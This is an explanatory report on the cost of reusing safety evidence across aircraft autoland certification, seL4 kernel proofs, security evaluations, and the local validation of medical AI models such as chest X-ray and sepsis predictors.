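Smaller aircraft provide a cleaner test, because regulators have approved the same automated function on several models. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, sells Autoland for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it activates itself when it detects that the pilot has stopped responding. Autoland then chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, radios air traffic controllers, lands the plane and stops the engine.

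The FAA first approved Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. Approvals for Daher's TBM 940 turboprop and Cirrus's Vision Jet followed that summer. Cirrus added Autoland to its SR series of piston aircraft in May 2025, and by the end of that year it was in use on retrofitted King Air 200s, which have two engines.

Three approvals in about four months are weak evidence that certification got easier after the first. Garmin had announced the system for the Piper and the Cirrus jet together, in October 2019, so the companies must have done much of the work in parallel. The gap of nearly five years before the first piston aircraft is also a poor measure of cost, since Cirrus may have had other priorities. To estimate a learning rate, we would need the engineering hours and test flights for each model, but the companies' announcements mostly cover approvals and features.

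Autoland's design suggests that its logic for choosing an airport, terrain maps and spoken radio messages can stay largely the same in a new aircraft. But each aircraft has its own landing speed, stopping distance and response to the controls, and Autoland has to operate its throttle, flaps, landing gear and brakes. Engineers have to tune these functions and test them again, including with simulated failures. Adapting Autoland to a new aircraft therefore probably costs a good deal more than copying the software.

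Certification requirements also depend on the aircraft's weight. The Piper and the Vision Jet both have a maximum weight of 6,000 pounds, the most an aircraft can weigh for the Changed Product Rule to let applicants start from the rules in the original certificate. The FAA can still require newer rules if it finds a change significant. The King Air is too heavy to qualify. In Europe, an application for a supplemental certificate on an aircraft in the King Air's class costs from €4,680 to €407,750 a year, depending on how EASA classifies the change. EASA can combine applications only within one type design, so Garmin would pay again for each new type.

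Experience in service could not have replaced much of this testing. A King Air near Denver made the first complete Autoland landing in a real emergency in December 2025, more than five years after the first approval. Until then, every approval had to rely on tests, analysis and evidence about the shared software.

### Rules for machine learning

Autoland uses conventional software. Functions learned from data, such as recognising a runway in a camera image, do not fit the existing standard for airborne software, DO-178C, which relies on written requirements. Regulators are therefore still deciding how to approve such functions.

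EASA has gone furthest towards detailed rules. In March 2024, it published the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025, it published its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out general methods for showing that a system is trustworthy, and EASA planned a second one to apply them to particular fields of aviation. Until such rules are final, applicants have to agree with EASA, project by project, on what evidence it will accept. The first applicants therefore pay for some work that later ones can reuse.

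The concept paper allows developers to reuse a trained model only after they assess what the new use changes. They have to compare the model's intended behaviour, operational design domain and performance with what the new application needs, and check that adequate documentation exists. This resembles the Changed Product Rule's test of whether old assumptions still hold, but it is probably harder to apply because a learned model's assumptions are partly hidden in its training data.

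The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is less specific. It sets out principles and plans but gives applicants no complete method of compliance. The agency wants to work within existing aviation rules and start with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterward. Evidence about a model that has stopped learning can apply to every aircraft that carries the same version. A model that keeps learning could come to differ from the one its developers tested, so the original evidence would gradually become less useful.

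Two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing machine-learning components. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. It covers the process from choosing data and training a model to installing it on aircraft hardware. If both the FAA and EASA accept the standard, it could save applicants from preparing different evidence for each agency.

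Suppose a company has approval for a runway-recognition system on one aircraft and wants to install it on another, with the camera three metres higher and a faster approach speed. If the computer and the trained model are the same, most of the evidence that the computer runs the model correctly should carry over, but the evidence that the model recognises runways may not, because the camera will view them from a different angle and the system will have less time to respond. The company would have to show that its existing images cover the new view or collect more, then repeat the tests that depend on them. If it retrains the model on the new images, it also has to check that recognition on the first aircraft has not got worse before using one version on both.

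## How much does reuse save in software assurance?

Conventional software should be one of the easiest parts of an aircraft to reuse, because its copies are identical and don't wear out. Most aviation software projects adapt existing systems, according to the textbook chapter *Software Reuse*. But the assurance evidence is harder to reuse than the software itself, because some of it applies only to a particular processor, compiler or aircraft. The best-documented saving comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers estimated that proving a second, similar kernel correct would take about 70% less work than proving the first.

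### How DO-178C grades software

Before applying DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers assess how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft. That severity sets the software's level, and each level has a list of objectives that the developer must meet. The table shows the number of objectives at each level, taken from *DO-178C Guidance*, a web page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software.

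| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The number of objectives is a poor guide to cost. Level A has only two more than level B, but one of them requires much more thorough testing. Suppose a program acts only if three conditions are all true. At level B, engineers can test its decision with one case in which it acts and one in which it doesn't. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four cases. Higher levels also require that people who did not write the software do more of the checking.

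The required level depends on what the software is used for, so the same code can need more evidence in a new use. If a company moves a level C operating system into a flight-control computer that requires level A, it must meet nine more objectives, even if the code is unchanged. Evidence for level A is enough for a level C use, so a company that expects many customers may choose to pay for level A at the start.

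### What the FAA allows developers to reuse

Until 2004, the FAA had no procedure for transferring accepted software evidence directly from one company's project to another's. Developers either resubmitted the evidence and repeated the work, or traced the evidence back through earlier approvals and justified it again. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (Advisory Circular 20-148, 2004) set out a procedure for components such as operating systems, software libraries and communication protocols. The agency wrote the circular for DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, but still lists it as active.

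For each objective, the component's developer claims full, partial or no credit. The developer also lists the assumptions behind each claim and the work left for the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system. Full credit means that the integrator only has to confirm that the assumptions hold for that objective. For example, if the developer assumed particular compiler settings, an integrator who changes them loses credit for every objective that depended on them.

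The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the component. Later integrators can use the component without another FAA review of its data, as long as they leave it unchanged, stay within the limits in the letter and find no new safety concerns.

Developers who reuse a component still have to test it with the rest of the software and on the new hardware, measure its timing and memory use, and analyse how it exchanges data with other components. They also have to test how it handles abnormal inputs, and sometimes test it in flight. If the component includes functions that the new system doesn't need, they have to make sure that nothing can activate those functions by accident. They must also look into any problems that earlier users have had with the component, and report their own.

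The FAA expected later projects to cost less but the first to cost more than usual, because someone has to prepare the evidence for people outside the project to use. It gave no figures. A few months later, Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that it was not yet clear whether the benefits would justify the cost, and no official measurement seems to have appeared since.

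Whether preparing a component for reuse saves money depends on how much work integrators have left. In an invented example, ordinary assurance costs 100 per project, and making the evidence reusable raises the cost of the first project to 150. If each later project costs 40, the company saves money by the second project, having spent 190 instead of 200. If each later project costs 80, it doesn't save money until the fourth. A component that needs extensive retesting on each aircraft may therefore never be worth preparing for reuse.

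A related document, DO-297, covers integrated modular avionics, in which many aircraft functions share the same computers. The Open Group's *Best Practices for Developing Safe and Secure Modular Software* explains that the shared hardware and software form a platform that hosts separate applications. Under DO-297, regulators can accept a system in stages, starting with a module of the platform, then each application, the complete system and finally its installation on an aircraft. DO-297 has separate procedures for changing an accepted module and for reusing it elsewhere.

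A manufacturer that replaces one application can keep much of the evidence for the others, provided it can show that the new one cannot take their memory or processor time. It therefore has to assure the barriers between applications to the level of the most critical application they protect. The manufacturer still has to pay for installation on each type of aircraft, because each has its own sensors, wiring and cockpit.

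### The first seL4 proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use the computer's memory and processor. If the kernel fails, no program running on it is safe. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, then proved that the code always follows it. A computer checked every step of the proof.

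*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) reports that verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years over four years and produced more than 200,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years, so assurance took about nine times as much work as the software. The developers spent roughly 9 of the 20 person-years on reusable tools, automation and libraries, and 11 on seL4 itself.

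The developers estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel, using the same methods, would take 6 person-years, a saving of 14. They would save 9 of those because the tools already existed, and the other 5 because the specific proof would take 6 person-years instead of 11. In the terms used earlier, the first saving is a shared cost that does not recur, and the second comes from learning. The estimate is a forecast by the people who had built the tools, and it applies only to a kernel much like the first. But it is based on unusually good records, and the developers were well placed to know which parts of the work they would not have to repeat.

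The finished proof also reduced the work of proving other things about the same kernel. The developers next proved integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without permission. Because they had already proved that the code matched the specification, they could prove integrity for the specification alone, which was much simpler. This took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what they thought working directly on the code would have taken.

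Proving confidentiality, which means that programs can't read data without permission, took almost 41 person-months. Nearly half of that went into making the specification more precise and repairing the earlier proofs to match. The earlier proofs still helped a great deal, but they couldn't be reused unchanged.

### What a change costs

The seL4 developers also recorded what it cost to update the proof when they changed the kernel.

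| Change | Size | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day to write | 2 or 3 days |
| System call that combines existing calls | A day to design and write | About a week |
| Faster route for messages between programs | A substantial optimisation | 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the design code and added 37% | 18 to 24 person-months |
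| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 12 person-months |

The last two rows show that the size of a code change can be a poor guide to how much work it takes to update the proof. The work on interrupts and memory affected about ten times as much code as the reply permissions, but updating the proof took at most twice as long. The proof depends on more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. The new reply permissions appeared and disappeared while the kernel was handling messages, which broke several invariants about permissions in general. The developers then had to repair proofs about parts of the kernel they hadn't changed.

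The same thing happened on a larger scale with a version of seL4 for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital programs share a processor with less important ones. In this version, programs need permission to use processor time. McInerney (2024) explains in *seL4 verification* that this change added only about 15% more code but required new invariants and affected old ones. In 2026, the seL4 project announced that it had completed the proof of correctness for this version on one type of processor, after work that was "years in the making".

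One reason for the high cost may be that proofs grow faster than the statements they prove. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 proved statements, taken from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them. They measured the size of a statement by the number of separate definitions it relied on, and found that

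length of proof ≈ k × (size of statement)²

where k differs from project to project. A statement that involves twice as many definitions therefore needs a proof about four times as long. Klein and colleagues also found that the effort of writing a proof rises in proportion to its length, so effort probably grows with the square of the statement's size too.

If the rule holds, dividing a system into parts saves work only when the connections between them are simple. A statement with 100 definitions would need a proof of length 100² × k, or 10,000k. Suppose engineers split it into two statements with 50 definitions each, and each half needs 10 more definitions to describe how it relies on the other. The two proofs would have a total length of 2 × 60² × k, or 7,200k, which is 28% shorter. But if each half needed 30 more definitions, the total would be 12,800k, which is longer than the original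 proof.

The pattern behind the rule is much weaker unless researchers first discount details in a statement that its proof never uses. Klein and colleagues describe a later study of about 200 collections of proofs. Only about 50 fitted the pattern well, though software proofs were prominent among those 50. They do not think anyone can yet use the rule to predict the cost of a new project. The rule still fits the seL4 records better than the idea that proof effort depends only on how much code has changed.

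### Moving seL4 to new processors

Of all the work on seL4, moving the kernel to another processor is the closest to entering a new domain. The cost varies widely with how different the new hardware is. If a circuit board has a processor and a set of features that the proofs already cover, engineers may need to change only a few settings, such as the kernel's address in memory. They can check by hand that the proof's assumptions still hold and leave the proof alone, according to an answer in the seL4 forum thread *How can I port seL4 to a new ARM hardware platform?*

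Verifying seL4 on a new family of processors, by contrast, still takes substantial work. Obenour (2020) asked on the project's mailing list whether 64-bit Arm would be harder to verify than 32-bit Arm had been. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, said it would not. The team had learned a lot from the first Arm proof and had already dealt with the difficulties of 64-bit processors elsewhere. But Heiser added that the two versions of Arm control memory and permissions so differently that this was "essentially a new port". In a later comment under a post on his blog, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (microkerneldude, 2021), he estimated that the unfinished 64-bit Arm proof still needed a few person-years of highly specialised work.

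If "a few" means two to four, the remaining work was roughly a fifth to a third of the 11 person-years spent on the first seL4-specific proof. The full port took more work than that, since some was already done, and it did not include the security proofs. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced the last of those, for confidentiality. Barry (2026) explains that the 64-bit Arm kernel manages two kinds of object that were new to the security proofs, and their contents can stay in the processor when it switches between programs. Proving that no information leaks this way required new techniques.

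The project made less use of its old proofs than it could have. seL4's *Architecture Split*, part of the project's documentation, explains that the developers began by copying whole proofs and repairing the copies. They later realised that much of the material was the same for every processor and started to separate it out. Many proofs are still duplicated, so any improvement to the kernel can require several similar repairs, and each port adds to the work of later changes. McInerney reported in 2024 that 18 of the kernel's 32 configurations had proofs.

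The evidence to maintain has also grown, from 200,000 lines of proof in 2009 to more than a million by 2022 (Andronick, 2022, *The seL4 Verification Journey*). The benefit is real, as the seL4 project reports that nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification since 2009. But even sound evidence can become useless if nobody maintains it. The project once had a separate analysis that guaranteed how quickly the kernel would respond. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) explains that the analysis tool and the processor timings behind it later became unusable, and describes work to rebuild the analysis on a newer processor.

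All these costs are for proofs written mostly by people, so AI that writes proofs could reduce them considerably. It would help less with deciding whether a specification describes what users need.

### Repeated security evaluations

Few products have a proof like seL4's. For most, buyers rely on an outside laboratory's assessment. There is a long record of such assessments under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A laboratory checks the product against a written list of security claims, and a national authority certifies the result. The standard's seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, determine how deeply the laboratory investigates.

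In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office reported that evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4 cost from about $100,000 to several hundred thousand dollars. They took from several months to around two years, and both cost and time rose with the assurance level. These ranges cover different products, so they don't show whether a company's second evaluation was cheaper than its first.

At the higher assurance levels, proof compares well with conventional evaluation on cost. The seL4 developers put the cost of their kernel and its first proof at $362 per line of code, and expected a similar kernel to cost $127. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, which requires less rigorous evidence than their proof provides. But a rule of thumb is weak evidence, and the $1,000 covers documents and outside reviews that the seL4 figures leave out.

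A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product. After changing the product, the company analyses which of its earlier evidence is affected. If the effect on security is minor, the certification authority can extend the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. If it is major, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again, but it can reuse its earlier results for the unaffected parts. The rule for altered aircraft is similar, but software changes far more often. A customer may have to choose between a certified version with a known weakness and a corrected version without a certificate.

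Governments have since changed the system to make evaluations quicker and easier to compare. The United States moved away from the numbered levels towards protection profiles, which set out requirements and tests for one type of product, such as firewalls. Each profile spreads the cost of designing those tests over every company that makes that type of product. More than two dozen countries also recognise each other's certificates, so companies can avoid repeating evaluations abroad. In 2014, those countries agreed to limit recognition to evaluations up to EAL2 unless a product met a jointly written profile.

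Since these reforms, many products have received a less thorough examination than they would have at EAL4, so quicker evaluations do not necessarily mean that assurance has become cheaper.

### Contracts between components

A modular safety case divides the argument that a system is safe into parts, usually one for each component. Contracts connect the parts by stating what each component guarantees and what it assumes about everything around it. For example, the maker of a brake controller might guarantee that the controller responds within 20 milliseconds, assuming that its power supply stays above 9 volts and that speed readings arrive every 5 milliseconds. A car company can then install the controller in a new model by checking the voltage and the readings, without repeating the maker's analysis.

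The advantage is greatest when a company changes only one component. If the new version meets the old contract, the arguments for the other components still apply. If the new version needs readings every 2 milliseconds instead of every 5, engineers can tell from the contract which other component they have to re-examine.

In a US military research programme, engineers used this kind of separation on Boeing's autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird. They ran its flight-critical software and its ordinary software on seL4, which kept the two apart. Klein and colleagues report that professional attackers with complete control of the ordinary software could not break out of it to interfere with the flight-critical software. The same team had successfully attacked an earlier version of the vehicle. The failed attack does not prove that the system is secure, but it suggests that engineers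 can change the ordinary software without assuring the flight-critical software again.

Three European research projects, OPENCOSS, SafeCer and AMASS, developed methods and software tools for reusing safety evidence between products and industries. Their case studies, from fields such as cars, trains and aircraft, showed that engineers can write safety arguments this way, but none of the projects seems to have produced an independent measurement of the hours saved. Such a measurement would require two teams to assure the same product, one with the reused evidence and one without, and few companies would pay for that.

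Good contracts are also expensive to write. The maker of the brake controller has to think of every feature of the car that could matter, including some that never varied in the cars it has worked on. Temperature, vibration and radio interference might all belong in the contract. If the maker leaves one out, the controller can fail even when all of the car company's checks succeed.

### Ariane 5

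The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996 because of an unstated assumption. Its European engineers had reused the motion-measuring unit from the smaller Ariane 4, along with the unit's software.

Part of that software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The original engineers protected some conversions of this kind against numbers that were too large. They left others unprotected because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and had reason to think those numbers would stay small. They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as quickly, and the number exceeded the limit.

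The software treated the error as a hardware fault and shut the unit down. The backup, which ran identical software, had just shut down for the same reason. The main computer then processed the unit's error report as flight data and turned the engine nozzles sharply, and the rocket broke apart.

Ariane 5 didn't need the calculation after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had left it running for a while after lift-off because it made it easier to restart a countdown after a late interruption. The FAA's later rule about functions that a new system does not use addresses this kind of risk.

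The inquiry board found that the reasons for leaving the number unprotected were missing from the code and obscured by the volume of other documents. The engineers had also left the real unit out of their full flight simulations, partly because they considered it already proven on Ariane 4. Including it would have shown that the Ariane 4 evidence no longer applied.

A contract that stated the limit would have made the fault easy to find, because an engineer could have compared one number with the rocket's planned path. A proof that the code was correct would have helped only if somebody had checked its assumptions. A valid proof for Ariane 4 could have assumed that rocket's lower speed, and such a proof would not have protected Ariane 5.

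### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had reused software from earlier models. One of those models, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical devices that prevented the beam from firing when the machine was set up wrongly. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection.

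The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a far stronger electron beam, with a metal target in its path to turn the electrons into X-rays. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the correction. The machine would then fire the strong beam without the target in place.

The Therac-20 had the same fault, but it only blew fuses because the protective hardware stopped the beam. Nobody recognised the fault as dangerous until after the accidents with the Therac-25.

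The record of the older machine was therefore evidence about the software and the hardware together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software made a dangerous error once in 1,000 treatments and the hardware safeguards failed to stop one in 10,000 of those errors. Patients would receive an overdose once in 10 million treatments, and the software would appear excellent. If the maker removed the safeguards, the rate would rise to one in 1,000. No amount of safe experience with the old machine could have revealed the software's own error rate unless someone had also counted the errors that the hardware stopped. The same applies to a driverless car whose test drivers prevent most of its mistakes and, as the 737 MAX showed, to an aircraft whose safety depends on how its pilots respond.

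### Which conditions learned components can meet

In all these cases, old evidence remained useful when the component was unchanged, its users knew what its developers had assumed about its surroundings, and engineers could tell which evidence a change had affected. It also helped when users told each other about the faults they found.

Learned components can meet some of these conditions as well as any other software. A company can stop training a model and install identical copies in every vehicle, so evidence from one vehicle that the computer runs the model correctly can apply to the others. Fault reports may even be more useful than usual, because a mistake in one vehicle is immediate evidence about every other vehicle with the same model.

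The assumptions behind a learned component are much harder to state than those of conventional software. The assumption that failed on Ariane 5 concerned a single number. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, and the assumption that matters is usually about what they depict. Engineers can specify the camera's height, the resolution and the range of brightness. But two images could meet all those conditions and still differ in a way that makes the model fail on one of them, and nobody knows how to list such differences in advance. An integrator can therefore confirm every written assumption without learning whether the model will work.

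The effects of a change are also harder to determine in an AI model. When seL4's developers alter the kernel, a computer rechecks all the proofs and identifies any that fail. A company that retrains a model has no such check. It can repeat its old tests, but they will reveal a new mistake only if one of them triggers it.

Guards, the simpler components that override a model when it leaves safe bounds, avoid some of this. Suppose a guard never lets a learned autopilot bank an aircraft more than 30 degrees. The guard's contract doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so the company could retrain the model without assuring that limit again. But the limit would not help if the model steered gently towards a taxiway it had mistaken for the runway.

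## Must medical and general-purpose AI be validated afresh for each use?

Hospitals that buy the same diagnostic software differ in their patients, equipment and working habits. Studies of X-ray and sepsis models show that good results at one hospital are a poor guide to results at the next, so some local validation is hard to avoid. A Stanford team that timed this work expected a repeat to take about a third less time. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can test for some dangers once per model. Whoever applies the model to a particular use still has to test it for that use, and a new version can make both sets of results out of date.

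### Chest X-rays at three hospital systems

Researchers often evaluate a diagnostic model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on new patients.

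| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other large hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Scores fell significantly in three of the five comparisons with outside hospitals. The other two were in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a moderate drop.

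The model trained on both hospitals had the highest score, but largely because the hospitals had very different pneumonia rates. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861 on the combined data. A neural network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia model could have learned to do the same. When the researchers tested the pneumonia model on one hospital at a time, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained at each hospital alone.

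The researchers tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A roughly tenfold difference between the hospitals raised the model's score on new patients from those two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana. Pooling data from many hospitals therefore doesn't remove the need for local tests, and a model can score much higher on pooled data than it will at any one hospital.

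### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical-records company Epic Systems released a model that predicts it, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

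Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital comparing its own results with a vendor's therefore has to check first that both measure the same thing.

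Later tests of the model at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Some hospitals got roughly the performance Epic had advertised. This variation is a stronger argument for local testing than the low score at Michigan, because a hospital could not have predicted its own result from any single outside test.

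In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, so the gap between the best and worst sites roughly halved. But all four had tuned the new model on local data first, so the researchers could not tell how well it would have performed without local tuning.

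The hospitals also needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. Even with a threshold chosen for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Those results may somewhat overstate the new model's performance. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, who made up 10% to 30% of cases. Live alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, but this is less worrying because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model arrived. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than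 100 organisations still used the old one.

### The case for repeated local tests

Developers usually test a clinical model on data from one or a few outside hospitals and, if it does well, treat it as fit for general use. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that each hospital should test the model itself. The hospital would first run the model on past records, then in "silent mode", without using its predictions to guide care. Analysts would compare those predictions with what happens to patients. After tuning the model, the hospital would start using it and repeat the tests at intervals.

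Their argument is strongest for models that use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. They say that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, people should ask how that was possible. The argument should be weaker for models that rely only on biology, although the X-ray study shows that even a medical image can reveal which hospital made it.

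Local validation also goes out of date. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement methods change over time as well as between places. A hospital that validated a model three years ago may have to repeat some of the work, even if the software is the same.

Local tuning can improve a model but makes evidence about it harder to share between sites. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection of postoperative infections* reports that tuning significantly improved predictions at academic hospitals with similar infection rates. Tuning also required many patient records, labour-intensive data preparation and continued monitoring at each site. Once 95 organisations have tuned a model separately, they have 95 different models, and a fault in one is weaker evidence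 about the others than if all the copies were identical.

### How long a local validation takes

Few hospitals have recorded the hours they spend on validation. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports the hours spent at Stanford auditing two models that predict which patients may die within a year, so that doctors can discuss patients' wishes with them in time. The audits took 145 hours in primary care, 88 in the cancer wards and 111 in general hospital medicine, an average of 115. Each took eight to ten months, mostly because people had other work and had to wait for replies.

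The Stanford team estimated that 40 of the 115 hours its audit took had gone into rewriting code and revising presentations, and that it could repeat the audit in 75. This is one of the closest things available to a measured split between shared and local work. If all 40 hours were a one-off and nothing else got faster, each later audit would still take about 65% as long as the first. But the 75 hours is a forecast, and another hospital without Stanford's code might save nothing.

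Much of the remaining work involved getting doctors to assess patients. In primary care and hospital medicine, the team spent an average of 24 hours asking doctors to do this and another 24 arranging chocolate as a reward. The cancer audit avoided both tasks because two doctors on the research team assessed their own patients. A hospital could therefore save more by making these assessments routine than by writing better software.

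The audits were also quicker than a stricter test would have been, because the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year or two, rather than waiting to see who died. In earlier studies, doctors' answers to this question had identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who later died, so they are a rough substitute for actual deaths.

Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports a far higher figure from the head of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of hospitals and technology companies. He said that a large hospital system was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. If it spent $2 million on ten models, each would cost $200,000 a year, about 17 times the $11,500 cost of an average Stanford audit at an assumed $100 an hour. Oversight includes monitoring and management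 as well as validation, which could explain much of the gap. He did not name the hospital system or break down its spending, so the figure is weak evidence about the cost of validation.

### Small hospitals

A small hospital needs as many sepsis cases as a large one to test a model equally well. If the model catches around 60% of cases, either hospital needs about 92 cases to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four systems in the 2026 study, had 1,850 cases in about a year and could collect 92 in under three weeks. A rural hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and a 3% sepsis rate would need about three years, and Epic might have replaced the model by then.

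According to a University of Minnesota summary of a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, 61% of those with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to do so. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that rural hospitals often lack the staff, equipment, data and funding to validate AI. Expanding to smaller hospitals may therefore look cheap partly because validation is skipped.

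### Shared laboratories

Hospitals could save money if someone else tested each model for all of them. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), by leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), proposed that shared laboratories do this. CHAI later planned about 30 laboratories with data from different parts of the country. Its members disagreed about who should pay. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*, one doctor suggested that buyers and developers split the cost, with developers paying a larger share over time.

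CHAI abandoned the network in early 2025. Its head said hospitals had proved more interested in monitoring models after installing them than in testing them before buying them. That October, senior federal health officials accused CHAI of trying to act as a regulator and said they would not make taxpayers fund such laboratories.

A smaller service did open in 2025, when the company BeeKeeperAI offered to test heart-failure models on data from Mount Sinai and the Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, its chief executive said that a simple test could take a week or two and that the price would depend on the data needed, how long the developer needed access, and the model's complexity. The service could not test a model on the buyer's own patients. Developers could also decide whether to publish the results,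 so a hospital might never see unfavorable ones.

Shared tests would still have been useful for Epic's first sepsis model. A laboratory that used a clinical definition of sepsis might have found the model's weaknesses before hundreds of hospitals installed it. But the laboratory could not have told Michigan to set the second version's threshold at 14 and Emory to set it at 37. The American Heart Association's assessment service tries to account for such local differences by using data from patients who resemble a particular hospital's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25*. Such data can match the patients' ages and illnesses, but probably not how quickly the hospital's staff order blood tests.

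Combining shared and local work is more realistic than relying on either alone. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) recommends that radiology departments use broadly trained models and shared testing tools, then validate the models and adjust thresholds locally. This would reduce the work at each hospital, but small hospitals would still have too few cases for the local steps.

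### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products, such as software that reads scans. It charges the same for an application whether ten hospitals buy the product or a thousand, so the cost of review is spread across all buyers. But manufacturers normally need another review for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and this requirement is a problem for software that improves with new data.

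In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new scanner, and assesses their risks. It also describes how it will collect data, retrain the model and test it, and specifies the results the new version must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Plans can cover adjustments for individual hospitals as well as updates for every customer.

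A change plan authorised by the FDA saves the cost and delay of another application, but the manufacturer still has to do the testing. The plan covers only changes that the manufacturer anticipated and that keep the product within its approved purpose. Under aviation's Changed Product Rule, regulators assess changes as they are proposed, while the FDA assesses some changes to medical products in advance, when it reviews the plan.

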